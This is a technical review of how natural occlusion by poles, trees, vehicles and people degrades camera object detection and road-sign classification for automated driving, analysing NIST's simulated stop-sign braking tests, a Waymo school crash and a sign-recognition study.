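# Natural occlusion by poles, bushes and trees as a cause of failure in object detection for driving

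## How object detectors work and what partial occlusion does to them

An object detector is a model that finds objects of given kinds in an image. For each object it detects, it returns a box marking the location, a class label, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Automated cars run detectors on their camera images many times a second, and other parts of the driving software use the boxes to decide when to slow down.

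Many of the things a car has to detect stand partly behind something else. Partial occlusion occurs when something nearer the camera hides part of a target. The occlusion is natural when nobody placed or shaped the covering object to deceive a detector, as with a lamp post, a hedge or a low branch. Crafted occlusion, which the literature calls adversarial, uses stickers or patches designed to make a model fail. The occlusion level is the percentage of the target that is hidden, and visibility is the percentage that is not. *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a paper on low-cost robot vision, describes occlusion as the main condition under which pedestrian detection fails in cluttered places.

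### From image to boxes

Almost all current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes by hand. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) divides the usual design of YOLO, a family of fast detectors common in industry, into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone passes the image through many layers of small learned filters. Early layers respond to edges and texture, and later ones respond to larger arrangements such as a wheel or a face. These responses, called features, form coarser and coarser grids as the image passes through the layers. In common YOLO models, each cell in the resulting grids corresponds to a block of the image 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. The neck combines the fine grids, which preserve position, with the coarse ones, which carry more information about what the object is. The head then computes candidate boxes for each cell, with a score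 for every class.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces three lines of development in detectors that produce the same kind of output. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and refine its box. One-stage detectors, such as YOLO, skip the proposals and predict over the whole grid at once, which is faster. Transformer-based detectors, starting with DETR, output a fixed-size set of predictions and learn to assign exactly one of them to each object.

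A YOLO-type head outputs thousands of candidate boxes, nearly all of them useless. The software removes most of them by discarding every box that scores below a confidence threshold. Several boxes usually remain around the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the best remaining box. According to Jocher and colleagues, most detectors based on convolutional networks still need this step, but their own YOLO26 learns to output one box per object and does not. Under occlusion, non-maximum suppression can also delete a correct box. If one pedestrian stands half behind another, their boxes overlap heavily, so the step may delete the box of the person behind.

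### How researchers score a detector

Researchers judge how well a predicted box is placed by comparing it with the hand-drawn one. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match gives 1. If the predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width, the IoU is 0.5, because the boxes share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds. A detection is commonly counted as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds 0.5.

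With that rule in place it is possible to count correct detections (TP), false reports (FP) and real targets without a correct detection (FN). Three ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

Lowering the confidence threshold normally reduces the miss rate but increases false reports. Mean average precision (mAP) summarises this trade-off. For each class, researchers move the threshold through its range, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve; mAP is the average of those areas over all classes. Some benchmarks also average over stricter IoU requirements. The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 0.409 and 0.575 when measured this way on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

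mAP is a rather coarse measure of safety. It can fall because the detector misses more targets, raises more false alarms or draws boxes that fit badly, and these errors have quite different consequences for a car approaching a crossing. It also combines results across many confidence thresholds, while a car runs at only one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Oksuz and colleagues, who argue for judging a detector at the threshold it will actually use. They trained a version of Faster R-CNN on one set of street images and tested it on another. At its working threshold, most of its errors were missed objects. The cause was unfamiliar scenery, not occlusion, but the result is some reason to look at the miss rate first.

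### What a confidence score means

A detection score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the detection is right only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated if, for example, about 80% of all its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Training does not guarantee calibration, because it teaches the network to give the right class a higher score than the wrong ones but does not require the scores to match real frequencies.

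Researchers check calibration by sorting detections into bins by score and calculating the share in each bin that match a real object. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes this method for cell images. Suppose 200 detections have scores between 0.8 and 0.9, averaging 0.85, and 120 of them match a real object. The detector is right 60% of the time in that bin, so it is overconfident by 0.25. The detection expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over all bins, weighted by the number of detections in each.

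A correction fitted after training can bring a detector's confidence scores closer to its actual chance of being right, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found on several standard datasets. But the correction depends on the images used to fit it, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that calibration often breaks on unfamiliar data, leaving scores too high or too low. Better scores also do not recover missed detections. In a test on street scenes with added fog, which *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also cites, recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still degraded the placement of the boxes.

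Under occlusion, the score matters mostly because the detector discards boxes that score below a threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes, citing Kuzucu and colleagues, that common evaluations fix this threshold at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5. A sign might score 0.8 in plain view and 0.45 behind a branch. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the occluded sign from the output, even if the network computed a good box for it, while a threshold of 0.3 would keep it. The miss rate under occlusion therefore depends on both the detector and its threshold, which makes it hard to compare two studies that chose different thresholds.

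A detector's confidence score does not always fall as its target becomes hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested this in simulated tabletop scenes for a robot arm, with a grocery item, such as a soup can, hidden behind a wall of similar items. The simulator counted the target's visible pixels, so the measure of visibility did not depend on any detector. The target was visible (at least 40 pixels) in every scene with three items in the wall, but in only 12% of scenes with twelve. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever object the user names in text, had an average score of 0.40 in both cases. Its boxes had moved to the neighbouring items. When the target was in full view, 29% of Grounding DINO's confident detections lay on it, and none did when the target was most heavily covered. The scores of two other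 models, OWLv2 and SAM 3, partly followed visibility; OWLv2's average fell from 0.12 to 0.04.

These were simulated groceries, and the covering objects belonged to the same category as the target. A tree does not look like a stop sign, so this mechanism probably matters little for a lone sign behind foliage. It could matter for a child half hidden by a bush with an adult in full view beside it, because a confident "pedestrian" detection would not show that the detector had found the child.

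### How an obstacle does its harm

Occlusion most obviously removes evidence. A pole down the middle of a stop sign hides most of the two central letters and a strip of red, and the grid cells that would have responded to them respond to the pole instead. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports a measurement of this kind of loss. The researchers pasted a single black rectangle over objects in real photographs, enlarged it in steps, and had a model estimate which way each object faced. The estimate was within 30 degrees for 79.8% of objects when they were uncovered, 74.8% when 40% of the object's box was covered, and 70.8% when half was covered. It then fell steeply, to 44.0% at 70% cover and 20.4% at 80%. Estimating orientation is a different task from detection, so the steep drop may come at a different level of cover for road signs. The same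 pattern of a slow decline followed by a steep one seems plausible for detectors too, because an object offers several clues to its identity and the model can still recognize it without a few of them.

Unlike a black rectangle, which has almost no visual content, real obstacles add features of their own. A pole adds two long vertical edges, and a bush adds dense, irregular texture. Each cell deep in the network draws on a wide patch of the image, so the obstacle's features mix with the target's even in cells that lie over the visible part of the target. The surroundings can mislead the detector in the same way. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) describes an earlier model that reduces the influence of misleading context under occlusion by keeping the object's features separate from those of its context. Because obstacles add features, a leafy branch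 may do more harm than a plain block at the same occlusion level, and results from plain blocks are best read as covering only the loss of evidence about the target.

Obstacles also break up a target's outline. Eight straight sides in the right arrangement are a strong clue that an object is a stop sign, and a head above shoulders above legs is a strong clue that it is a person. A pole cuts the outline in two, and a hedge replaces the target's lower edge with the hedge's own. If the network learned mainly from whole outlines, these changes make the target look less like the training examples, and the score tends to fall.

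A detector that finds a partly hidden object may still draw the wrong box. The hand-drawn box often encloses the whole object, including the hidden part, while the detector may box only the visible part. If a hedge hides the lower 40% of a pedestrian, a box round the rest has an IoU of 0.6 with the full box and passes the usual test. If the hedge hides 55%, the IoU is 0.45, and the detection counts as both a miss and a false report. A central pole can cause the same failure while hiding less. If it hides the middle 32% of a sign's width, the strip on either side makes up only 34% of the sign, so a box round one strip fails, though a box spanning both would be nearly perfect. A shortened box can also distort the estimate of distance. *Occlusion for Free* found that two ways of judging distance from a single camera err in opposite directions when something covers the target.

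*Occlusion for Free* tested three possible remedies for occlusion: masking parts of objects during training, using attention mechanisms that favour visible parts, and adding estimated depth. None improved detection on images unlike the training data, at least in the configurations tested.

### A pole in front of a sign

How much does a thin object hide? Take a sign 0.75 m wide with a pole 0.2 m wide standing 5 m in front of it, and a camera exactly in line with both. The pole is nearer the camera than the sign, so it blocks a strip of the sign wider than itself. With the camera at distance $D$ metres from the sign, similar triangles give

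$$\text{hidden share of the width} = \frac{0.2}{0.75} \cdot \frac{D}{D-5}$$

From 30 m the hidden strip is 0.24 m wide, or 32% of the sign. From 10 m it is 0.40 m, or 53%. Covering can therefore grow as the car approaches. (For an octagonal stop sign the share of the area is larger still, about 39% and 64%, because the pole crosses the sign where it is tallest.)

As the car approaches, the visible part of the sign gets wider in the image even though a larger share of the sign is occluded. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign is 25 pixels wide at 30 m, of which 17 are visible. At 10 m it is 75 pixels wide, of which 35 are visible, about twice as many. Occlusion percentages from studies at different distances are therefore not interchangeable.

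Exact alignment is also unusual. It can last on a bend, or where the sign stands at the end of a street, but on a straight road the camera normally passes a few metres to the side. The table gives the share of the sign's width that is hidden when the camera is in line with the pole, and when the camera's path runs 3 m to the side of the sign.

| Distance to sign | Camera in line | Camera 3 m to the side, pole directly in front of sign | Camera 3 m to the side, pole 0.5 m nearer the road |
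|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 29% | 28% | 28% |
| 40 m | 30% | 8% | 30% |
| 30 m | 32% | 0% | 32% |
| 20 m | 36% | 0% | 23% |
| 10 m | 53% | 0% | 0% |

When the pole is directly in front of the sign, the view is clear once the car is within about 35 m. If the pole is half a metre closer to the road, the sign stays partly covered until the car is about 17 m away. Whether a clear view comes in time depends on the stopping distance, which is the distance the car travels from the moment a hazard could be recognised until it stops. A still photograph shows the sign from only one distance, whereas a moving car gets a series of images in which the pole covers the sign differently, and it may need only a few good ones.

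### Partly hidden and fully hidden targets

When the in-line camera is within 6.8 m of the sign, the pole hides the sign completely. No light from the sign then reaches the camera, so no camera detector, however good, can report it from that image. The driving software may still track the sign from earlier images, or slow the car in case an obstacle is hiding something, but both happen outside the detector.

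A crash that appears relevant here happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school. The preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigator, draws on video from the car and a school camera. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

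Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's own model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the initial speed and the braking but does not give the impact speed or say when the system detected her. If Waymo is right about the timing, the detector worked, and the open question is whether the car should have been going slower past a line of vehicles at a school. On 28 January the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened a preliminary evaluation into a similar question, whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school and the children nearby. Its notice says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, which differs slightly from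 the queue of vehicles in the NTSB's account.

Neither inquiry has led to a published finding. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its final reports tend to be slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a separate Waymo case to take 12 to 24 months. On the same schedule, this one would finish between early 2027 and early 2028. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions the regulator's evaluation of the crash but gives no outcome.

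## Stop signs behind trees, vehicles and people: the NIST braking-distance tests

A car needs to detect a partly covered stop sign early enough to stop. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards, published tests of this in January 2026. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign about two thousand times, usually with an obstacle in the way or a change to the sign itself. Each time, they checked whether five detectors recognised the sign while the car still had room to brake. They also made two drives with a real car.

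The braking-distance tests grew out of earlier NIST work on measuring a detector's uncertainty. *Lessons Learned from the NIST Automated Vehicle Program* (Vassilev, 2024) showed one detector's output at three moments during an approach. At long range and high speed, the detector did not separate a car from the truck in front of it. Somewhat closer, it separated the two but labelled the truck as a car and a bush as a person. At short range and low speed, it found many more objects and placed the nearest ones more precisely. Vassilev listed the effect of speed and distance as the next topic to investigate.

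### Five detectors on a simulated road

The tests used two YOLO models (YOLOv8 and YOLOv9), two sizes of DETR, and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. All five were trained on COCO, whose 80 object classes include stop signs. They are general-purpose detectors, and a company building automated cars would normally train its own on far more road images, so the absolute distances below are weak evidence about any car on sale.

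The tests simulated the road in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that draws the view from the car's camera under chosen weather and sunlight. The car approached the sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h). A simulator can repeat exactly the same approach with only one condition changed, which is nearly impossible outdoors.

NIST's obstacles included a tree, a pole, two kinds of bush, a pedestrian and an ambulance in two positions. NIST also tested graffiti, an adversarial patch, a blurrier copy of that patch, a low-resolution version of the sign, and a fire truck parked behind the sign. NIST calls all of these "adversarial", but in this report the plants, pole, pedestrian and ambulances count as natural occlusion and the patches as crafted occlusion.

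The first set of tests had 972 scenarios. The team varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's direction and the sun's height over three levels each, and used all 3⁵ = 243 combinations in each of four scenes. One scene had a clear view, and NIST labelled the other three low, moderate and high occlusion. The labels rank the scenes but don't give the percentage of the sign hidden, so the results cannot be put on the same scale as those from studies that measure occlusion. The "high" scene appears to be the one with the fire truck. If so, it tests camouflage rather than occlusion, because nothing covers the red sign, which stands against a red vehicle.

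The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with harsher weather and the rest of the obstacles.

### How much road a car needs

A car's stopping distance has two parts. The car first travels at full speed while the system reacts, and then it brakes. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$, friction coefficient $\mu$ (a measure of the tyres' grip) and gravity $g$ = 9.81 m/s², the standard formula is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

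At 30 mph, $v$ is 13.4 m/s. With a reaction time of one second and $\mu$ = 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car travels 13.4 m before braking and 12.2 m while braking, for a total of 25.6 m. NIST's figure for the dry simulated road is 25.55 m. The same inputs give 5.8 m at 10 mph and 19.7 m at 25 mph, which are also very close to the values NIST used on the real road.

Rain changes only the braking distance. If the wet road has a friction coefficient of about 0.4, braking takes 22.9 m and the whole stop takes 36.3 m. NIST still applied the dry-road distance to the simulated runs in rain, which keeps the runs comparable but makes the rainy ones look safer than they would be.

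In one of the runs described below, the detectors recognised the sign only when the car was within 13.55 m, instead of by 25.55 m. The car travels 13.41 m during a one-second reaction time, which leaves 14 cm for braking, so it would pass the sign at almost 30 mph. This speed depends heavily on the reaction time, and a computer may need much less than a second. The table gives the car's speed at the sign for several reaction times, calculated with the same formula.

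| Sign recognised at | Dry, 1 s delay | Dry, 0.5 s | Dry, no delay | Wet, 1 s delay | Wet, 0.5 s | Wet, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.55 m | stops at the sign | stops | stops | 21 mph | 13 mph | stops |
| 13.55 m | 30 mph | 20 mph | stops | 30 mph | 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 8 m | 30 mph | 28 mph | 18 mph | 30 mph | 29 mph | 24 mph |

Recognizing a stop sign at 13.55 m is too late under NIST's assumptions, though a car that began braking instantly on a dry road could just stop in time. Recognizing it at 8 m is too late even for that car.

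### Averaging the five detectors

At each distance, NIST calculated the mean of the five confidence scores for the stop sign and their standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A group of models used together like this is called an ensemble, and the spread of its scores gives a rough estimate of uncertainty. NIST's 2023 slides, *Robust AI for ADS*, describe ensembles of around 200 networks but list computing time as an obstacle, since a car has to respond within a fraction of a second. Using five ready-made detectors applies the same idea with less computation.

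NIST counted the sign as recognised when the mean score reached 0.75. On a graph of mean score against distance, this threshold is a horizontal line and the stopping distance is a vertical one. The two lines bound what NIST calls the safety quadrant, where the mean score is high enough and the car is still far enough away to stop. For an approach to be safe, the mean score must reach 0.75 before the car reaches the stopping distance, then stay above 0.75 all the way to the sign.

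To pass NIST's test, the five detectors need a mean score of 0.75. If a detector that misses the sign scores zero, as the near-zero means in several runs suggest, a run with three perfect scores and two misses averages only 0.60 and fails. At least four of the five detectors must therefore find the sign for the run to pass.

NIST chose a threshold of 0.75 partly to avoid false alarms, and it cites a common practice of using thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80. There is a good case for a lower one. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a detector by the greatest distance at which its confidence score multiplied by the IoU exceeds a chosen value with a chosen probability. It recommends setting both the value and the probability to about 0.1 to 0.3 for emergency braking in front of pedestrians, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm,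 and to 0.6 to 0.9 for tasks such as keeping a lane at high speed. The same number is a stricter threshold on this scale than on NIST's, because a badly placed box lowers the product. But the reasoning also applies to stop signs, and several of NIST's runs would have different results at 0.5.

### The runs in detail

With a clear view in good weather, the mean score passed 0.75 well before 25.55 m and kept rising as the car approached, while the five scores grew closer together. NIST describes eight other simulated runs in detail.

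| Run | Obstacle or change | Weather and light | Mean score at 25.55 m | Mean score above 0.75 for good from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Ambulance | Clear day | about 0 | under 13.55 m |
| 325 | Ambulance | Rain at night | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| 330 | Ambulance | Rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Ambulance | Cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Tree | Extreme rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | about 8 m |
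| 438 | Altered sign | Clear, high sun | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| 690 | Altered sign | No cloud or rain, sun ahead at −10° | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| 842 | Altered sign | Dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

#### An ambulance by the road

Run 117 is the study's least ambiguous evidence that an ordinary obstacle can delay recognition past the point of safe braking. The weather was clear, and the only important difference from a normal approach was a parked ambulance covering part of the sign. The mean score stayed near zero for most of the approach, including at 25.55 m. The scores then spread widely as some models detected the sign before others, and the mean crossed the threshold only within 13.55 m.

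The other three ambulance runs also had rain, darkness or fog, and the detector recognised the stop sign at 11 to 12.5 m. Most of the distances NIST reports are 3 m apart, so a difference of a metre or two between runs means little. These conditions therefore shortened the recognition distance by at most a few metres, in addition to the twelve or more lost to the ambulance. NIST concludes from the whole set of runs that fog and low light impaired recognition most, which may be true on average, but in these four runs the ambulance clearly had the larger effect.

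The most likely reason all five detectors failed for so long and then recovered so quickly is that the sign came out from behind the parked vehicle as the car approached. The vehicle is wide and opaque, and from far away it may have hidden nearly all of the sign. "Moderate occlusion" therefore describes the scene from only one viewpoint. If the ambulance hid the whole sign until the car was about 15 m away, the earlier misses were not detector errors. NIST does not report how much of the sign was hidden at each distance, although a simulator can calculate this exactly. Without that information, the run cannot show whether the detectors were weak or the view was blocked.

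Confidence also fell during the approach in run 325, on a rainy night. The mean score climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m and passed 0.75 about a metre later. A single detector dropping from 0.65 to zero is enough to cause that 0.13 fall in the mean. NIST is concerned that the driving software might release the brakes if it has started to brake and the sign then seems to vanish.

The effect of a short gap in detection depends on how the software uses earlier images. At 30 mph the car covers 3 m in 0.22 seconds, during which a camera taking 30 images a second records about seven. Tracking software that keeps a sign in memory for half a second would bridge a gap of this length. The NIST tests score the detectors without a tracker, so they show the gaps that a tracker would have to bridge.

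#### A tree in a storm

Run 156 is the only run reported in detail in which a plant, a tree, covered part of the sign. The weather was full cloud, the heaviest rain the simulator offers and fairly dense fog, with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon. The mean score at 25.55 m was about 0.70, just short of the threshold. It rose above 0.75 at 19.55 m, immediately fell well below it, and fluctuated until the car was about 8 m from the sign. The five scores differed widely for most of the approach.

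NIST describes this as a catastrophic failure, and the run does fail by NIST's own criterion. But a mean of 0.70 at the stopping distance is possible only if at least four of the five detectors had found the sign and at least two had scored it above 0.5. In the clear-weather ambulance run, none of them had found it at that distance. Unlike the ambulance, the tree allowed early detection, but detection was unstable and remained so at distances where the car should already have been braking.

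The shapes of the obstacles may partly explain that difference. An ambulance has one solid edge, which uncovers the sign steadily as the camera moves. A tree has gaps, so a detector might see most of the word STOP from one position and a few red fragments from the next. But rain and fog were also factors, and scores can fluctuate even when nothing blocks the view. Jiang and colleagues recorded a detector on a highway as it followed a car in plain view. Its scores stayed at 0.90 or higher up close, but beyond about 70 m they wavered and briefly fell as low as 0.24. That was at much longer range than the NIST runs, but heavy rain and fog could plausibly cause the same instability at shorter range.

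A run with the same tree on a clear day would show how much of the fluctuation came from the tree. The second set may well include such a run, but NIST does not describe one. Run 156 is therefore evidence about the combined effect of trees and storms, and cannot be used to estimate how far a tree alone delays recognition.

#### A sign with its surface changed

In run 438 the sign was unobstructed under a clear sky and high sun, but the team had changed its contrast, texture and colour. The mean score held at about 0.65 from 43.55 m to 34.55 m, so at least four detectors gave the sign a nonzero score at long range. By 31.55 m the mean had dropped to about 0.15. It rose to 0.40 at the stopping distance and 0.70 at 22.55 m, then fell to 0.42 at 16.55 m and recovered at about 8 m.

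This was the most erratic of the eight approaches, and it happened in perfect visibility. It shows that a change to the sign's surface can do great harm, but it doesn't prove that a deliberate attack is worse than a tree, because the description of the sign doesn't settle which item on NIST's list it was. The sign might have carried one of the patches, whose optimised patterns come from research on fooling detectors, or it might have been the low-resolution version, which was not designed to fool them.

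Run 690 used an altered sign with the sun straight ahead. The mean score was again 0.40 at the stopping distance, rose to 0.82 at 19.55 m, fell back to 0.40 at 16.55 m and recovered at about 8 m. NIST takes this as evidence that the sun's height has a profound effect. The scores do not support this, because they are close to those from run 438, in which the sun was high. The sun's angle is also odd for a test of glare, since −10 degrees is below the horizon and NIST uses the same value elsewhere for night. Dense fog had a clearer effect, keeping the mean near 0.02 in run 842 until the vehicle reached the stopping distance.

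### Two drives with a person in front of the sign

For the road tests, the team used a car with a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but gave the detectors only the camera images. A person stood partly in front of a real stop sign. A human drove the car, so the detectors' output had no effect on it.

The first drive was at 10 mph, with the driver slowing to about 5 mph. The mean score passed the 0.75 threshold about 28 m from the sign and stayed high until 12 m. At about 10 m it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and the five scores spread apart. It rose back above the threshold at about 7 m, a metre before the stopping distance of 6 m for that speed.

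When the average drops to 0.15, the five scores add up to only 0.75, so at least three detectors, and probably four, had lost the sign or nearly lost it. NIST calls the loss inexplicable, but the person's position could explain it fairly simply. An obstacle close to the sign can cover more of it as the camera approaches, as the pole did in the earlier example, and can move across the sign as the angle changes. The person may also have moved. The gap lasted about 2 m of travel, which is roughly half a second at 10 mph and nearly a second at 5 mph. It is harder for a tracker to bridge than the gap in the simulated rain.

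In the second drive, at 25 mph, the mean score was close to zero from 39 m down to the stopping distance of 19 m, with almost no spread. It then rose sharply and passed 0.75 just before 13 m. A car that began to react at 13 m and braked after a one-second delay would pass the sign at about 22 mph. A car that braked immediately on a dry road would stop more than 4 m before the sign.

The detectors recognised the sign at 28 m in the slow drive and at 13 m in the fast one. NIST set out to study speed, but two drives are not enough to show whether speed caused this difference. Motion blur is the obvious mechanism, but it looks too weak. A car at 25 mph moves 11 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is 20 m from a sign that stands 3 m to the side, that movement shifts the sign by less than one pixel in the image, where the sign is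 about 37 pixels wide. Vibration could add some blur, but a small difference in where the person stood, or in the car's position in the lane, could easily matter more.

The road tests confirm that late recognition and sudden losses of confidence happen with real images. NIST also treats them as confirmation that the simulator gives realistic results, but they cannot confirm the simulated distances because the obstructions were different. Neither drive used an ambulance, a tree or a pole, and none of the eight simulated runs described in detail had a person in front of the sign.

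### When all five detectors agree on a low score

Disagreement among detectors about whether a sign is present can at least serve as a warning to slow down. The fast road drive shows that this warning is lost when all the detectors miss the sign, because their output is then the same as on a road with no sign. NIST calls this a systemic failure and considers a low mean with a small spread worse than a low mean with a large one.

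Suppose one of the five detectors scores the sign at $s$ and the others miss it. The mean is then $s/5$ and the standard deviation is $2s/5$. No set of five scores with that mean has a larger standard deviation, so the spread can be at most twice the mean. As the mean approaches zero, the spread must too, whatever the cause of the failure. Spread is therefore informative only once at least one detector has begun to detect something. NIST describes the spread in run 842 as exceptionally wide almost throughout, but that cannot be right for the stretch where the mean was about 0.02, since the spread there could not exceed 0.04.

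In run 117, the scores spread apart mainly between about 25 m and 10 m from the sign, so the warning began at roughly the last point where the car could still have stopped in time. In the fast road drive, there was no useful warning before the car reached its stopping distance.

Adding more detectors helps less than one might expect, because their misses are far from independent. If five detectors each missed a sign 20% of the time, independently, all five would miss it together about once in 3,000 approaches. But the same body or vehicle hides the same part of the sign from all five, and all five were trained on the same photographs. An ensemble is much better at catching errors specific to one model than errors caused by the image itself.

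*Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) addresses silent misses more directly, by proposing an alarm based on the detector's internal feature maps. When a detector missed a sign, these maps often still showed a strong response, in some cases at the sign's location. Such an alarm could help when a sign is half covered and scores too low, but not when it is completely hidden.

The other idea is to change what the vehicle does when it detects nothing. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (2021) describes a tram that planned to stop at every signal unless its cameras positively identified the signal as permitting it to go, so a missed detection could cause a needless stop but could not make the tram run a signal. This was possible because the tram had the location of each signal. A car with a reliable map of stop signs could follow a similar rule, and a tree in front of a mapped sign would then matter much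 less. The rule fails for anything that is not on the map, including temporary or newly installed signs and pedestrians.

### How far the results reach

NIST chose the eight simulated runs as examples because they showed strong degradation. It says that a significant portion of all the scenarios went well, but it does not break the failures down by obstacle. The runs therefore show that such failures can happen, but not how often a particular obstacle, such as a tree, causes one.

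The study offers even less on poles and bushes, which were among the obstacles in the second set but appear in no detailed run. If the team divided the set's 1,056 scenarios evenly among the twelve obstacles and altered signs on its list, each had 88, enough to be informative. NIST has published its source code, so another group could run the pole, the tree and each bush separately in clear weather, record the hidden share of the sign at every distance, and compare the distance at which each detector first recognises it. This would take a modest amount of work and show how roadside objects affect detection far better than the published runs do.

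The detailed runs do not measure false alarms, because all of them approach a real stop sign. They show how much a high threshold delays recognition, but not how often a lower one would cause needless braking at red shop signs or advertisements. A threshold of 0.5 would probably turn some of the failed runs into successes, perhaps including the one with the tree at 25.55 m, but these data are not enough to determine whether it would be a better setting for a car.

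NIST acknowledges that CARLA is not photorealistic, that its weather is simplified and that its camera shows no motion blur. These limitations matter more for a tree than for an ambulance. A vehicle blocks the view in much the same way whether or not its paint looks real, so the geometry of the ambulance runs should carry over fairly well to real roads. The effect of a tree depends on leaf texture, small gaps, shadows on the sign and movement in the wind, which are among the harder things to simulate. It is unclear whether the simulation overstates or understates this effect.

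No detector in these tests operated a brake. NIST inferred danger from the scores and a formula, and real driving software would also use tracking, maps and other sensors. In *RACF* (2026), a detector did trigger the braking, and the car missed the stop or braked too late whenever an artificial patch covered 90% or more of the stop sign. In its next project, *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, NIST will connect complete driving systems to CARLA, check some of the measurements on a physical research car, and judge whether each system chose the best action available to it.

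## Recognising road signs partly covered by branches and other objects

In the NIST tests, the detectors had to find only stop signs, which have a unique shape. Many other road signs share an outline. British 30 and 50 speed limit signs differ by one digit, and most warning triangles differ only in the symbol inside. A car's software can therefore draw an accurate box around a partly covered sign and still get its meaning wrong. Deciding what a sign means is called classification. Researchers usually test it on pictures of single signs, so the model does not have to search a whole street scene.

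### Photographs of covered signs

Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) tested sign recognition under natural occlusion in *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*. Volunteers took 5,746 photographs of 26 types of sign in real streets. Some signs were in full view, while tree branches, billboards or other objects partly hid the rest. The paper does not give separate results for each kind of object, so it cannot show whether branches hinder recognition more than poles do.

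The photographs are spread very unevenly across sign types. Three types make up 51.5% of the photographs, the ten rarest make up 4.4%, and one type appears in full view in only one photograph. The team therefore kept only 12 types, including give way, pedestrian crossing, a speed limit of 40 and three arrow signs, and added pictures from a public collection.

The team first trained its own small network, with four convolutional layers, and reached an accuracy of 96%. It then tried larger networks already trained on other images. Retraining only the last layer gave accuracies of only 50.6% for EfficientNetB0 and 51.9% for ResNet. Retraining all the layers worked much better for several networks, and the best, VGG16, reached 99%.

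These high scores apply to models trained on images that included covered signs. The paper does not report separate accuracy for visible and covered signs here, or explain how the team divided the photographs between training and testing. If volunteers photographed the same sign several times, the training and test sets could both include photographs of that sign behind the same branch. The 99% score is probably too high for a sign on a new street.

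A YOLO11x model trained on 11,000 images, all showing signs in full view, correctly identified 95% of visible signs but only 64% of covered ones. It did worst when more than 50–60% of the sign was hidden.

Occlusion may not have caused all of that loss. The 11,000 training images are almost twice the volunteers' whole collection, so many must have come from elsewhere or been altered copies. If the 95% was measured on similar images and the 64% on the volunteers' photographs, the second test included unfamiliar kinds of pictures as well as covered signs. The loss is large enough that occlusion probably explains much of it, but the full 31 percentage points can't be confidently attributed to occlusion.

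EfficientNetB0 and ResNet, also trained on visible signs only, scored 56.25% and 52.08% on covered ones. These figures are weaker evidence. Both networks had scored only slightly above 50% in the earlier test with one retrained layer, so occlusion may not explain their low scores. The percentages also exactly match 27 and 25 correct answers out of 48, which suggests a small test set. With 48 pictures, chance alone could easily shift a score by seven points.

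These figures cover only classification and don't measure how often a detector would find a covered sign in a full scene. A car has to do both. If a detector finds 80% of covered signs and a classifier then reads 64% of those correctly, the car gets about half of all covered signs right. A detector that misses a sign outputs nothing, whereas a classifier that has to choose one of 12 labels outputs the wrong sign when it fails. Mistaking a left arrow for a right arrow would matter more than most errors, but the study does not list which signs the models confused.

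#### Pasted shapes instead of real branches

Photographs of covered signs are scarce, so artificial ones would be convenient. Gimaletdinova's team wrote a program that pasted squares, stripes and other shapes over pictures of visible signs. The team trained YOLO11x and its own network on the altered pictures, then tested both on real covered signs. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 82%.

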